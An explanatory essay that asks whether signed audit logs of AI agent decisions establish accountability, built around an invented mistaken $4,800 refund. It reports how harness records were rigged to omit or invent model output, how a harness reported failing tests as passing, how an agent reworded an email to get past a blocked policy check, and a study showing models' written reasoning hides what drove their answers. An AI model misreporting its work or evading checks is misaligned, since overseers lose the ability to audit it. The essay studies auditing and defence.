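# Do Cryptographically Signed Audit Logs of AI Agent Decisions Establish Accountability?

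## What a signed agent log contains and what accountability requires

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. A signed audit log is a record of those actions with cryptographic marks that make later changes detectable. Companies sell these logs as proof of what an agent did and who approved it. They usually promise accountability, meaning that when something goes wrong, a court, regulator or auditor can use the log to find out who is responsible. How far the logs deliver this depends on what the cryptography proves and on what accountability requires, most of which has little to do with cryptography.

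Take an invented case. A customer asks an online retailer's agent to refund $4,800 for a camera. The retailer takes cameras back for 30 days, and this customer bought theirs 94 days ago, so the agent should have refused. But the retailer had just sent the same customer a replacement lens cap, the order-lookup tool returned the lens cap's delivery date, and the agent took that for the date of sale. A shift supervisor pressed "approve" and the money went out. The log gained this entry:

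| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Agent and model | refund-agent-07, model version 5.1 |
| Policy version | refunds-v14 |
| Tool call | issue_refund |
| Arguments | order 88213; $4,800; reason: "return within 30 days" |
| Approver | R. Lindqvist, shift supervisor, 14:03:15 |
| Hash of previous entry | 7c1e…a940 |
| Signature | 3fd2…08bb (retailer's logging key) |

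Real designs look much like this. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for agents that work across company boundaries, records the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a fingerprint of the arguments instead of their text, so that an auditor can check an entry without reading customers' data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records more: the action the model proposed, the rules that software applied to it, the human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the documents the agent had read, the code versions, and any other agent that asked for the action. It excludes the model's reasoning because that varies between model providers and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. So the lens cap, the actual explanation of the refund, does not appear in the entry.

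### How hashes, signatures, chains, timestamps and checkpoints work

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 scheme. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. The software has to write each entry in a fixed format before hashing it, because two programs that order the fields differently would get different hashes for the same refund. A hash alone protects very little, because whoever edits the entry can compute a new hash to match.

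To sign an entry, the retailer's logging software uses a private key to compute a value from the entry's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. Suppose the retailer falls out with the company that supplied the model, and an employee wants a refund to look like the model's fault. The employee changes "refunds-v14" in the entry to "refunds-v15", a later and stricter policy that would have blocked the payment. The altered entry will fail the check unless the employee has the private key and signs it again.

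Chaining the entries makes a log harder to alter undetected. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so if someone changes entry 5,000, it no longer matches the hash in entry 5,001. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way. But someone with the signing key can quickly rebuild every later entry to match the change. Cutting entries off the end leaves a shorter chain that still verifies, and only someone who holds one of the missing entries will notice.

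Closing both gaps requires an outside party. A timestamping authority receives a hash, adds the time from its own clock, signs the two together and sends them back. The retailer can then show that the entry existed by 14:04 on 12 November. An entry made up after the customer's dispute began would have no such stamp. Someone planning to cheat could still have two versions of an entry stamped that day and choose between them later.

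Checkpoints prevent most of that. The log's keeper periodically gives a fingerprint of the whole log to someone it does not control. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and build a tree of hashes over each batch, so that one value, M(t), represents everything in batch t. They then compute R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1)), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. They publish R(t) on a public blockchain, so each published value depends on all the batches before it. With 100 events per batch, this cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on synthetic agent activity, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and "fork" (two different histories shown to two different readers), with no false alarms.

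| Change to the log | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Someone without the key edits the policy version | The signature |
| The key holder edits one entry and signs it again | The hash in the next entry |
| The key holder rebuilds that entry and all later ones | A checkpoint from after the entry |
| Someone cuts off the latest entries | A checkpoint, or a copy of a later entry |
| Someone writes an entry weeks late and backdates it | The trusted timestamp |
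| The keeper shows two readers different logs | A checkpoint that both can see |
| The software never writes the entry | None of these |

Longer intervals between checkpoints leave more time to alter the log. If the retailer sends its checkpoint at midnight, the employee with the key has about ten hours to rewrite the refund entry. If the retailer loses its log or declines to hand it over, the outsider has only the 32-byte checkpoint, which contains no entries.

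### Five questions about the refund entry

An outsider who has the entry must separately find out whether it is unchanged, whose key signed it, whether the log is complete, whether the entry is true, and whether the person named had authority to approve the refund and did approve it.

Cryptography is very good at detecting changes to a record. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, bound the probability that a signed record of a research computation passes the check while differing from what the observing software recorded. That probability is at most the chance of forging a signature plus the chance of finding a hash collision, and both are practically zero. The bound assumes that the signing key is safe and that the software recorded what really happened.

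The retailer's logging key produced the signature on the refund. The supervisor signed nothing; the harness, the software that runs the agent, entered "R. Lindqvist" as text in a field. This arrangement is common. *Notarized Agents* (2026) surveys schemes for signed "receipts" of agent actions and describes several in which the agent's operator or platform holds the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry its own signature, tied to the approver and the specific action. That would help, but *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems* (2020) points out that a digital signature means only that some hardware or software performed an operation on a person's behalf. Keita and Homan would give the key to a party with no stake in the record, but they concede that anyone who stole it could produce valid records of anything.

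Signatures cannot show that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof. An agent might have paid only the refunds in the log, or it might have paid one more that the harness did not record. The signed entries and the checkpoint would be identical in both cases, so checking them cannot reveal which one happened. Given a full list of what the agent was allowed to do, a single authentic entry can show that it broke a rule, but no number of signed entries from the audited company can show that it never did. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, and experiments on agent records support the proof's conclusion. A separate record kept by another party, such as the payment company's own list of refunds, would help.

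A signature also does not make an entry true. The reason in the entry, "return within 30 days", was false when the agent supplied it, and the signature preserved the mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that cross organisational boundaries, states that a company's signature on a record does not prove that the action happened, only that the company committed to the record's accuracy. That commitment has some value because the retailer cannot later give a different reason, but a signature can offer nothing more here. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees the truth of new entries once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log.

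Of the five questions, authority depends least on cryptography. Shift supervisors at this retailer might be allowed to approve refunds only up to $2,000, and the supervisor might have had the request on screen for only two seconds. The entry records a name and a time, but not the approval limit or how long the request was on screen.

### Two meanings of non-repudiation

Vendors call the benefit of signed logs "non-repudiation", a term that has different meanings in cryptography and law. In cryptography, it means evidence that a particular key signed a particular message. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* claims that an agent cannot later deny an action in the log, as long as nobody has stolen the organisation's key. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, makes a stronger claim. A protected component, the kernel, holds the agent's key, and a valid signature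 with a valid chain of certificates is supposed to establish that the named agent performed the recorded action, unless someone compromised the kernel. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because an intact kernel can sign a mistaken entry.

Keita and Homan give a formal definition of *agent nonrepudiation*. It starts with a rule, D, that specifies which actions must be recorded, such as every tool call. For each such action that an agent executes, the log must contain an entry that links the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs at the time, and the action's place in the order of events. After that, no party, including the agent's operator, can deny or alter any of the three without a checking program rejecting the log and locating the altered entry.

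They also require completeness "by construction", meaning that no action covered by D can take effect before its entry is in the log. Most logging products would have difficulty meeting this condition, and telling the agent to log its own actions does not satisfy it. For the retailer, the payment system would have to accept refund calls only through the recorder. Even then, the guarantee applies only to actions covered by D, which exclude a refund that an employee enters by hand at another terminal.

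The identity in this definition is an agent's, which does not establish whether a person meant to approve the refund. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes key-holder non-repudiation, which engineers can reliably achieve, from intent non-repudiation, which would prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect and remains an open problem. An agent gets from the task a person approves to the command it runs through probabilistic reasoning that leaves no cryptographic trace, and more cryptography will not solve this. The paper's remedies are to have a person approve each consequential action, as the retailer had tried to do, or to prove formally that the action falls within the original instruction.

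McCullagh and Caelli (2000) explain in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* that under the common law a person can always repudiate a signature, either as a forgery or as a genuine signature obtained through fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. When someone denies a signature, the party relying on it has to prove it genuine. Cryptographers define non-repudiation to mean that nobody can later refute a verified signature, which either shifts that burden to the supposed signer or removes the right to object. McCullagh and Caelli think this is wrong, because verification happens after the signing and shows which key made the signature, not who used it. A witness to a paper signing protects against false denials, but a digital signature has no such witness, and malicious software can steal a key without its owner noticing.

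They do not simply side with the signer, though. If the key sits on an ordinary computer, the relying party cannot prove who used it any more than the signer can disprove it, so neither rule about the burden of proof works well. They propose a secure signing system that outsiders can evaluate. Without waiting for such a system, engineers and e-signature vendors were still describing a signed record as one that its signer will not be able to deny, according to *the myth of non repudiation* (2012), on the Canadian law site Slaw.

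The supervisor in the refund case could reply that a colleague used the supervisor's open session, that the screen showed the purchase was in time, or that a manager wanted the queue empty by three. The first reply denies the act, while the other two admit it but dispute how it should be judged. The signature on the entry is valid whichever reply is true.

### Accountability, liability and many hands

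In political science, Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. Transparency is also not enough for accountability, because publishing a record does not oblige any particular body to examine it.

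A signed log belongs to the informing stage of this relationship. If the retailer's auditor can call in the supervisor, the policy team and the model's supplier, ask how a 94-day-old purchase passed a 30-day rule, and ensure that the answers have consequences, then the retailer has accountability and the log has improved it. Storing and verifying the log does not provide accountability by itself.

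Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or bear a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate it with responsibility. Either can exist without the other. The model's supplier might credit the retailer $4,800 under their contract without explaining anything. The supervisor might have to explain everything to a manager and take a formal warning, but owe no money.

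Bovens's definition requires an actor, but six parties contributed to the refund. The policy author wrote "within 30 days" without specifying which date the agent should count from. The maker of the order-lookup tool labelled the latest delivery date "order date", and the model's supplier trained a model that accepted the label. The harness vendor designed an approval screen that showed the amount and the agent's reason but no dates. The retailer, as deployer, gave one supervisor several hundred approvals a shift, and the supervisor approved the refund. The supervisor is the only person named in the log entry, which records the policy and model versions but nothing about the screen, the workload or the label.

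Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, extends it to machine learning, where one company builds on another's model, which may itself have had many contributors. The refund closely fits Nissenbaum's original observation that the most visible cause of a mishap is often not where people made the decisions that mattered. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same split of control and knowledge among model providers, system providers and deployers, with toolmakers often outside the regulatory categories. Some of the confusion is deliberate. *No One to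 Blame* (2026) lists blame deflection, in which actors push accountability onto each other, the AI system or its users.

Individuals can still be held responsible despite all this. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, keeps two ordinary tests: whether a person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance excuses only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager who did not foresee this particular refund can still be responsible if they should have known that hundreds of approvals a shift would produce mistakes like it. Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. For example, "the approval screen went live without the purchase date" can probably be traced to someone, even if no one is obviously responsible for "the retailer lost $4,800." A log helps a good deal with the causal test because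 it records who did what and in which order, but it shows much less about what people knew or what pressure they were under.

A forum can also assign accountability without working out who did what. Bovens describes four strategies: hold the organisation as a whole to account, hold the person at the top to account, hold any member to account for the conduct of all, or hold each person to account for their own contribution. The last is the fairest and needs the most evidence. An approver field gives the forum one name but no way to compare that person's contribution with anyone else's, so it makes this strategy look easier than it is.

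### The case for signed logs

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) state the proponents' position that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability." They say an auditor has to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The first four depend on the last, integrity, because even a log that seems complete is worthless if its keeper could have rewritten it undetected. They grade integrity from no protection, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system.

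They do not argue that signatures are enough. They also prove that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many events it contains. The refund entry is valid but lacks the purchase date, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent kept the 30-day rule. This is an argument for better logs. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

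Nian and colleagues' definition of accountability requires less than Bovens's. They consider accountability achievable once an auditor can determine compliance and trace responsibility from the record alone, even if no one has to answer questions or face consequences. The claim "no accountability without auditability" is also too strong as a universal claim, because a forum can hold a whole organisation to account using a bank statement and some testimony, without learning which component failed.

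The claim is much stronger when the parties distrust each other and each keeps its own records. Bindschaedler and colleagues design for this situation, in which the operator may have a reason to alter past records and neither side's servers can be treated as neutral. Without a signed log and an outside checkpoint, the model's supplier has only the retailer's word that refunds-v14 was in force on 12 November. With a signed log and an outside checkpoint made before the dispute began, the retailer can no longer swap in refunds-v15, and the parties can turn to why v14 allowed the refund.

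## Agent logs tested: what an outside auditor can check

The checkpoint in the refund case stops the retailer from swapping policy versions once a dispute has begun, but it doesn't prevent the harness from writing a false or incomplete record at 14:03. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies that earlier step in real agent software. Its auditor arrives after the run, has only the record the harness left, and tries to determine whether that record is complete and true.

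### Logs with one writer

Dai and colleagues used a language model to search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. None of the frameworks kept one. Three kept a log that software can add to but not edit, but the program under examination wrote that log itself. The other thirteen kept no such log. The model had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last. No human annotator rechecked these verdicts, so individual ones could be wrong, but the overall result isn't surprising. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on agent records and also found little reporting of tamper-evident ones.

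A framework could easily add a hash chain, so Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding agent, and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A signature would have passed too, because the harness computes both from whatever it has written.

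Those harnesses were rigged, but SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, lost content as released. It accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. On 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Such a record contains nothing false and looks complete and orderly. If the retailer's harness worked this way, the model could ask to refund the camera, refund the lens cap and close the complaint in one reply, and the log would contain only the one call it made afterwards.

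Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. An auditor who has only the record can't tell whether it is misleading.

### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether a good enough reader could spot the problems anyway. They ran five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair problems. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 with GPT-5.5, which they used on only three of the harnesses. Three language models and a panel of human volunteers then read records and answered questions about what had happened.

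In 74% to 91% of the first 140 runs, the three models used the record to correctly name the software fault that the agent had been working on. With only the final code, they did so in at most 17% of runs. An ordinary log is enough for a company that trusts its own harness and wants to fix a bug.

The model readers were much worse at judging their evidence. Dai and colleagues traced who had written each passage the models cited. Between 41% and 69% of the citations rested on something other than the agent's own words, and only 16% to 22% rested on material from outside the harness. Every model overstated the first share, by 18 to 55 percentage points. That should worry anyone who plans to have a language model review agent logs and report which parts to trust.

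Dai and colleagues next made copies of 115 records, each with one item removed, changed or added, and asked readers to identify the altered records.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected 85% of the alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records as altered. Claude Sonnet 5 performed best overall, but it missed half of the alterations.

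Omissions were even harder to detect. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether records from the rigged aider harness were faithful. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek's model rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so its rejections were no sign that a reply was missing. Both models did well at detecting invented sentences when asked directly. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

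### A second writer

Every harness has to call the model and act on files and programs. Dai and colleagues put a separate logging process at both points, outside the harness's control. One part logged each request to the model and each reply, and the other logged every program that started and every file that changed. Software then compared these logs, which they call a ledger, with the harness's record. Events in the ledger but missing from the record were omissions, and entries in the record with no match in the ledger were inventions or rewrites.

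The comparison exposed all 28 false records that the hash chain had passed. The fairest test used the runs with GPT-5.5, because the researchers had finalized every comparison rule before the runs began. In that test, the software reported 64 of 66 alterations. Its check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 clean records. Its check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

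The comparison did less well in an earlier test. It flagged 109 of 115 altered records in five formats, but with only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never reaches that part of the ledger. After reading the records, the researchers added exceptions that reduced the false alarms to one. An auditor facing an unfamiliar log format should probably expect a false alarm rate closer to 37 in 115 until someone has worked out the rules for that format.

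A model that knew the rules wrote 100 fabrications over two rounds, and 35 got past the original check. After a one-line change, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

A retailer that runs the second writer itself can rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. The provider's copies are a good check when the provider has no stake in the outcome. In the refund dispute, the model's supplier is one of the parties, so the retailer might reasonably want a copy held by someone else as well.

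A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its log, so that both accounts agree. The researchers tested this case with a harness that reported failing tests as passing. The ledger of model traffic contained the false result, but the record of programs held the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure. That record exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the harness had a test failure to misreport, and it raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

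The evidence comes from five harnesses and one operator, on coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Coding agents do nearly everything on a machine the operator can watch, but the refund agent acts through a payment company, so that company would have the best record of its effects. Dai and colleagues also found that giving readers the ledger barely changed how often they named the fault; the ledger's value came from the mechanical comparison.

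A ledger of model traffic would let an auditor find the mistake in the refund within minutes, which the signed entry cannot do. The ledger would contain the lens cap's delivery date because the harness had to send the order-lookup result to the model. It would also contain a lot of customer data, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to settle a claim, with limits on access and retention.

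### Five dimensions of an auditable agent

A second writer helps with omissions and inventions, but an accurate log can still lack what an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues describe five dimensions of auditability, each corresponding to something an auditor has to establish. The refund entry does well on only one of them.

| Dimension | What the auditor needs | The refund entry |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Relevant actions, with enough detail to reconstruct them | Has the refund call, lacks the order lookup and its result |
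| Lifecycle coverage | Retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs | Has the approval, gives no sign of earlier attempts |
| Policy checkability | Every field that a rule depends on | Lacks the purchase date |
| Responsibility attribution | The chain from user to agent to tool to service | Names one approver |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes | Signed and chained |

In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent sends an email after a person approves it, but the log leaves out that a policy check blocked the first version and the agent then reworded it. Without lifecycle coverage that includes those earlier steps, an auditor can't tell an ordinary approval from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

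Nian and colleagues measured the 8.3-millisecond median overhead in tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts a model's tool calls before they run. It checks each call against policy, sends doubtful ones to a person, and writes a signed and chained record. Aegis added less than 14.7 milliseconds to 95% of 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

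Nian and colleagues give Aegis their highest integrity grade because outsiders can verify its signatures. The rigged aider runs show that this grade guarantees little about a log's content. Aegis would count as a second writer only if the people who control the harness did not also control Aegis and its key. Nian and colleagues also concede that Aegis only partly supports responsibility attribution. It records which agent or session made the call, but not the full chain of delegation behind the call.

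Researchers tested one fallback for missing logs, a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can tell who wrote what. The method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in the main tests, but only 22% to 24% after the researchers stripped all agent identifiers. An auditor also cannot use it to tell whether anyone followed a policy.

### Claims about every action

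Companies usually make claims that cover many actions, such as that a person approves every external email or that every action is in the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and an undecidable verdict must identify the missing record. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires certain systems to allow logging but does not specify which records settle a given claim.

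The paper uses the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy requires each external email with an attachment to be covered by a grant, a permission issued by a separate authorization server. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The claim is that every such email in March complied. Three systems keep relevant records: the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

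| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | All three records agree on one email, and the server recorded a person's approval | That email complied |
| C | The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway logged delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | The March claim is contradicted |
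| D | The agent's log names no grant, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour | That email is undecidable |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | The fourth email is undecidable |

In State C, somebody apparently clicked "confirm". The paper relies here on a September 2026 draft for an AI Identity Management System (AIMS), from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Under the draft, a click in the agent's own interface is not sufficient authorization until the system ties it to a grant from the authorization server. The retailer's approver field may well record only such a click.

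AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, though as a draft it creates no legal duty. Its minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine the action's effect. A retailer could meet the minimum by logging "issue_refund" without recording that the refund was $4,800. AIMS also leaves each deployer to define its own policies and the criteria for meeting them.

In State C, the auditor can reject the claim for the whole month because the claim covers every email. One email outside the policy makes it false, no matter how many others complied or how many entries are missing. The auditor has to establish that the agent sent the email and that no earlier grant covered it. The gateway's record and the agent's own entry show that the agent sent it, and a signature makes it harder for the firm to disown an entry that counts against it. The server's log shows that there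 was no grant, but only if the log is complete. In State D, the surviving records also contain no grant, but this doesn't prove there was none, because someone may have approved the email during the lost hour.

Supporting the claim is much harder. The proof about unrecorded refunds applies here too, because the firm's signed entries and checkpoints would look the same if the agent had also sent a forbidden email that its log omits. Since the records are consistent with the claim being either true or false, a rule that never errs has to return "undecidable" unless the auditor has an independent record that would show the omitted email.

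The same proof applies to approvals. If only the audited company records them, its records could look the same even if nobody had approved anything. The retailer's approver field, signed or not, therefore can't support the claim that "a supervisor approves every refund." The retailer would need an approval record that covers the order and the amount, from a system that the team running the agent doesn't control. The paper suggests that people approve limited batches through such a system, because asking them to confirm each action may only train them to accept whatever the agent proposes.

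In State E, the gateway lists an email that the signed log does not. A person may have sent it from the same account, so the auditor can't yet blame the agent or accuse the firm of hiding an entry. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need the gateway to record which program sent each message. Financial auditors run a similar test when they trace outside records into a company's books.

The proofs assume that the independent systems accurately record what passes through them and that the company never logs an action it did not take. They show what an auditor needs but not that it is enough, since an agent might bypass the gateway. The email records are teaching examples, and nobody has yet tested how well auditors apply the method.

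### Checking a log by replay

Signed logs can prove far more when a program fully defines correct behaviour. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers, called nodes, belong to organisations that may not trust each other. Each node keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives, along with its other inputs and outputs. When node A sends node B a message, A attaches a signed statement of its latest hash, and B's acknowledgment includes the same from B. Each node then holds proof that the other logged the message. If B later hands over a log that omits the message, the hashes will not match, and A can show this to anyone.

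Other nodes, called witnesses, periodically fetch B's log. They run the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software that B should be running and compare the outputs with those in the log. Any difference proves that B departed from the rules. Haeberlen and colleagues can therefore promise that witnesses will never expose an honest node. They also promise that if a node's misbehaviour affects an honest node, the witnesses will eventually expose the offender or an accomplice, or keep one of them under permanent suspicion.

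*Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) gives a general definition of accountability for cryptographic protocols and applies it to contract signing, voting and auctions. The definition uses a judge, a procedure that examines a run of the protocol and blames particular parties. According to *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015), Kuesters and colleagues assume, for each protocol, a complete set of rules about whom to blame, and design a separate judge.

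The judge's verdict can be more or less specific. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as logical formulas. For example, dis(A) ∧ (dis(B) ∨ dis(C)) blames A and at least one of B and C, where "dis" means dishonest. A verdict is fair if it blames no honest party. The strongest form of accountability identifies individual culprits, while a weaker form identifies only a group that contains one, such as "either the retailer or its supplier". Many disputes over agents will probably produce nothing more specific than that.

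An agent can also break a rule without causing the harm that follows. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the film *Flight*, in which a pilot flies drunk but the plane dives because maintenance staff failed to replace a part. An auditor could use a log to prove the pilot's misconduct and still not know what caused the dive.

### Why language-model agents seldom qualify

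PeerReview requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, which hosted language models usually don't do. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), their output varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding in the arithmetic depends on how the provider groups requests. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for markets in which agents buy services from each other, lists auditing by re-execution as unavailable for language-model components and relies instead on payments and reputation to deter fraud.

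This may be the easiest of the problems to fix. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model replays exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites experiments in which regenerated text matched the original in more than 98% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce), and others in which it matched exactly on fixed hardware. Deliberate randomness need not prevent checking either, since Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi note in *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation* that extensions of PeerReview cover randomized systems. But a 98% match is not enough for PeerReview itself, whose witnesses treat any difference as proof of a fault and would accuse honest operators. It would suit a looser, statistical check that a company used the model it claims to have used.

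Exact replay would still leave the harder problem of deciding what to compare the output with. Haeberlen and colleagues assume a reference program that defines correct behaviour, but a language model's weights define only what that model does. If a witness reran the refund agent on the same inputs, the agent would presumably approve the same mistaken refund. The replay would confirm that the model ran as recorded, and the audit would count the mistake as correct behaviour.

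PeerReview also warns that a faulty weather station could report a light breeze as a gale, and that replay would not reveal the error without readings from elsewhere. The retailer's order-lookup tool made the same kind of error when it returned the lens cap's delivery date as the order date.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, show how much is possible when these conditions do hold. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and commits to the effect it expects. After an accident, their software changes or removes a message and reruns the events to see whether the harm still happens. It then grades responsibility with

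ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is a smallest set of messages whose change would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other messages that must stay fixed to show this. If two agents each send a command that would have caused the accident alone, both commands have to change, and each agent gets ½. The refund needed both the agent's request and the supervisor's approval, and changing either would have stopped it, so each would get 1. These grades are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

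Causation therefore does little to separate the agent's responsibility from the supervisor's. Du and Chen instead compare each party's recorded conduct with a list of duties fixed in advance. In a test on a team of models solving school mathematics problems, the method's error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model that read the log and picked a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the method assigned no blame, while the language-model judges picked a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

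This is the best experimental case for signed agent records so far, but it depends on three demanding assumptions: the software replays exactly, agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a key. Du and Chen met the replay condition by running open-weight models on their own machines, one request at a time. They use repeated runs and a statistical estimate when a hosted model makes exact replay impossible.

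The list of duties matters even more. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and varied only the duties, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of incidents. Whoever writes the duties can therefore strongly influence who gets the blame. With the same signed log, the supervisor is at fault if the retailer's list requires the approver to verify the purchase date, but the harness vendor is at fault if the list requires the approval screen to show that date.

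Du and Chen also prove that, however good the log, a test of recorded conduct alone can't both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every wrong answer that caused harm. An agent can follow all the rules and still get the answer wrong. To catch every harmful error, the auditor has to know the right answer, which for the refund means finding out when the customer bought the camera.

### What a recorded reason is worth

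The refund entry includes a reason, "return within 30 days", and many buyers of agent logs would like a fuller one. A signature can show that the text of a reason hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the agent made the decision for that reason.

In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, then examined the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, an auditor reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint. Both models are old now, and answering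 quiz questions is different from paying refunds, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. But the experiment shows that a fluent and plausible explanation can leave out the decisive influence.

A second writer doesn't close this gap. Dai and colleagues point out that most of what readers cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent produced them. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced a decision from what justified it. The lens cap's delivery date influenced the refund but didn't justify it. The 30-day rule would have justified a refund that met its terms, but this refund didn't meet them.

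The reason field still has some use, more as a claim to test than as an explanation to believe. The retailer can check "Return within 30 days" against its sales records and would see at once that the refund was wrong. A vaguer reason, such as "customer eligible under policy", would give an auditor nothing to check.

To find out whether the purchase date caused the refund, the retailer could rerun the agent with the camera's real purchase date in place of the lens cap's. One run would prove little on a hosted model, but if the agent refused the refund in nearly all of fifty runs with the camera's date and granted it in nearly all of fifty with the lens cap's, the date was very probably the cause. The retailer would need the lookup result, the full instructions and continued access to model version 5.1, but the signed entry preserves only the version number.

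## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

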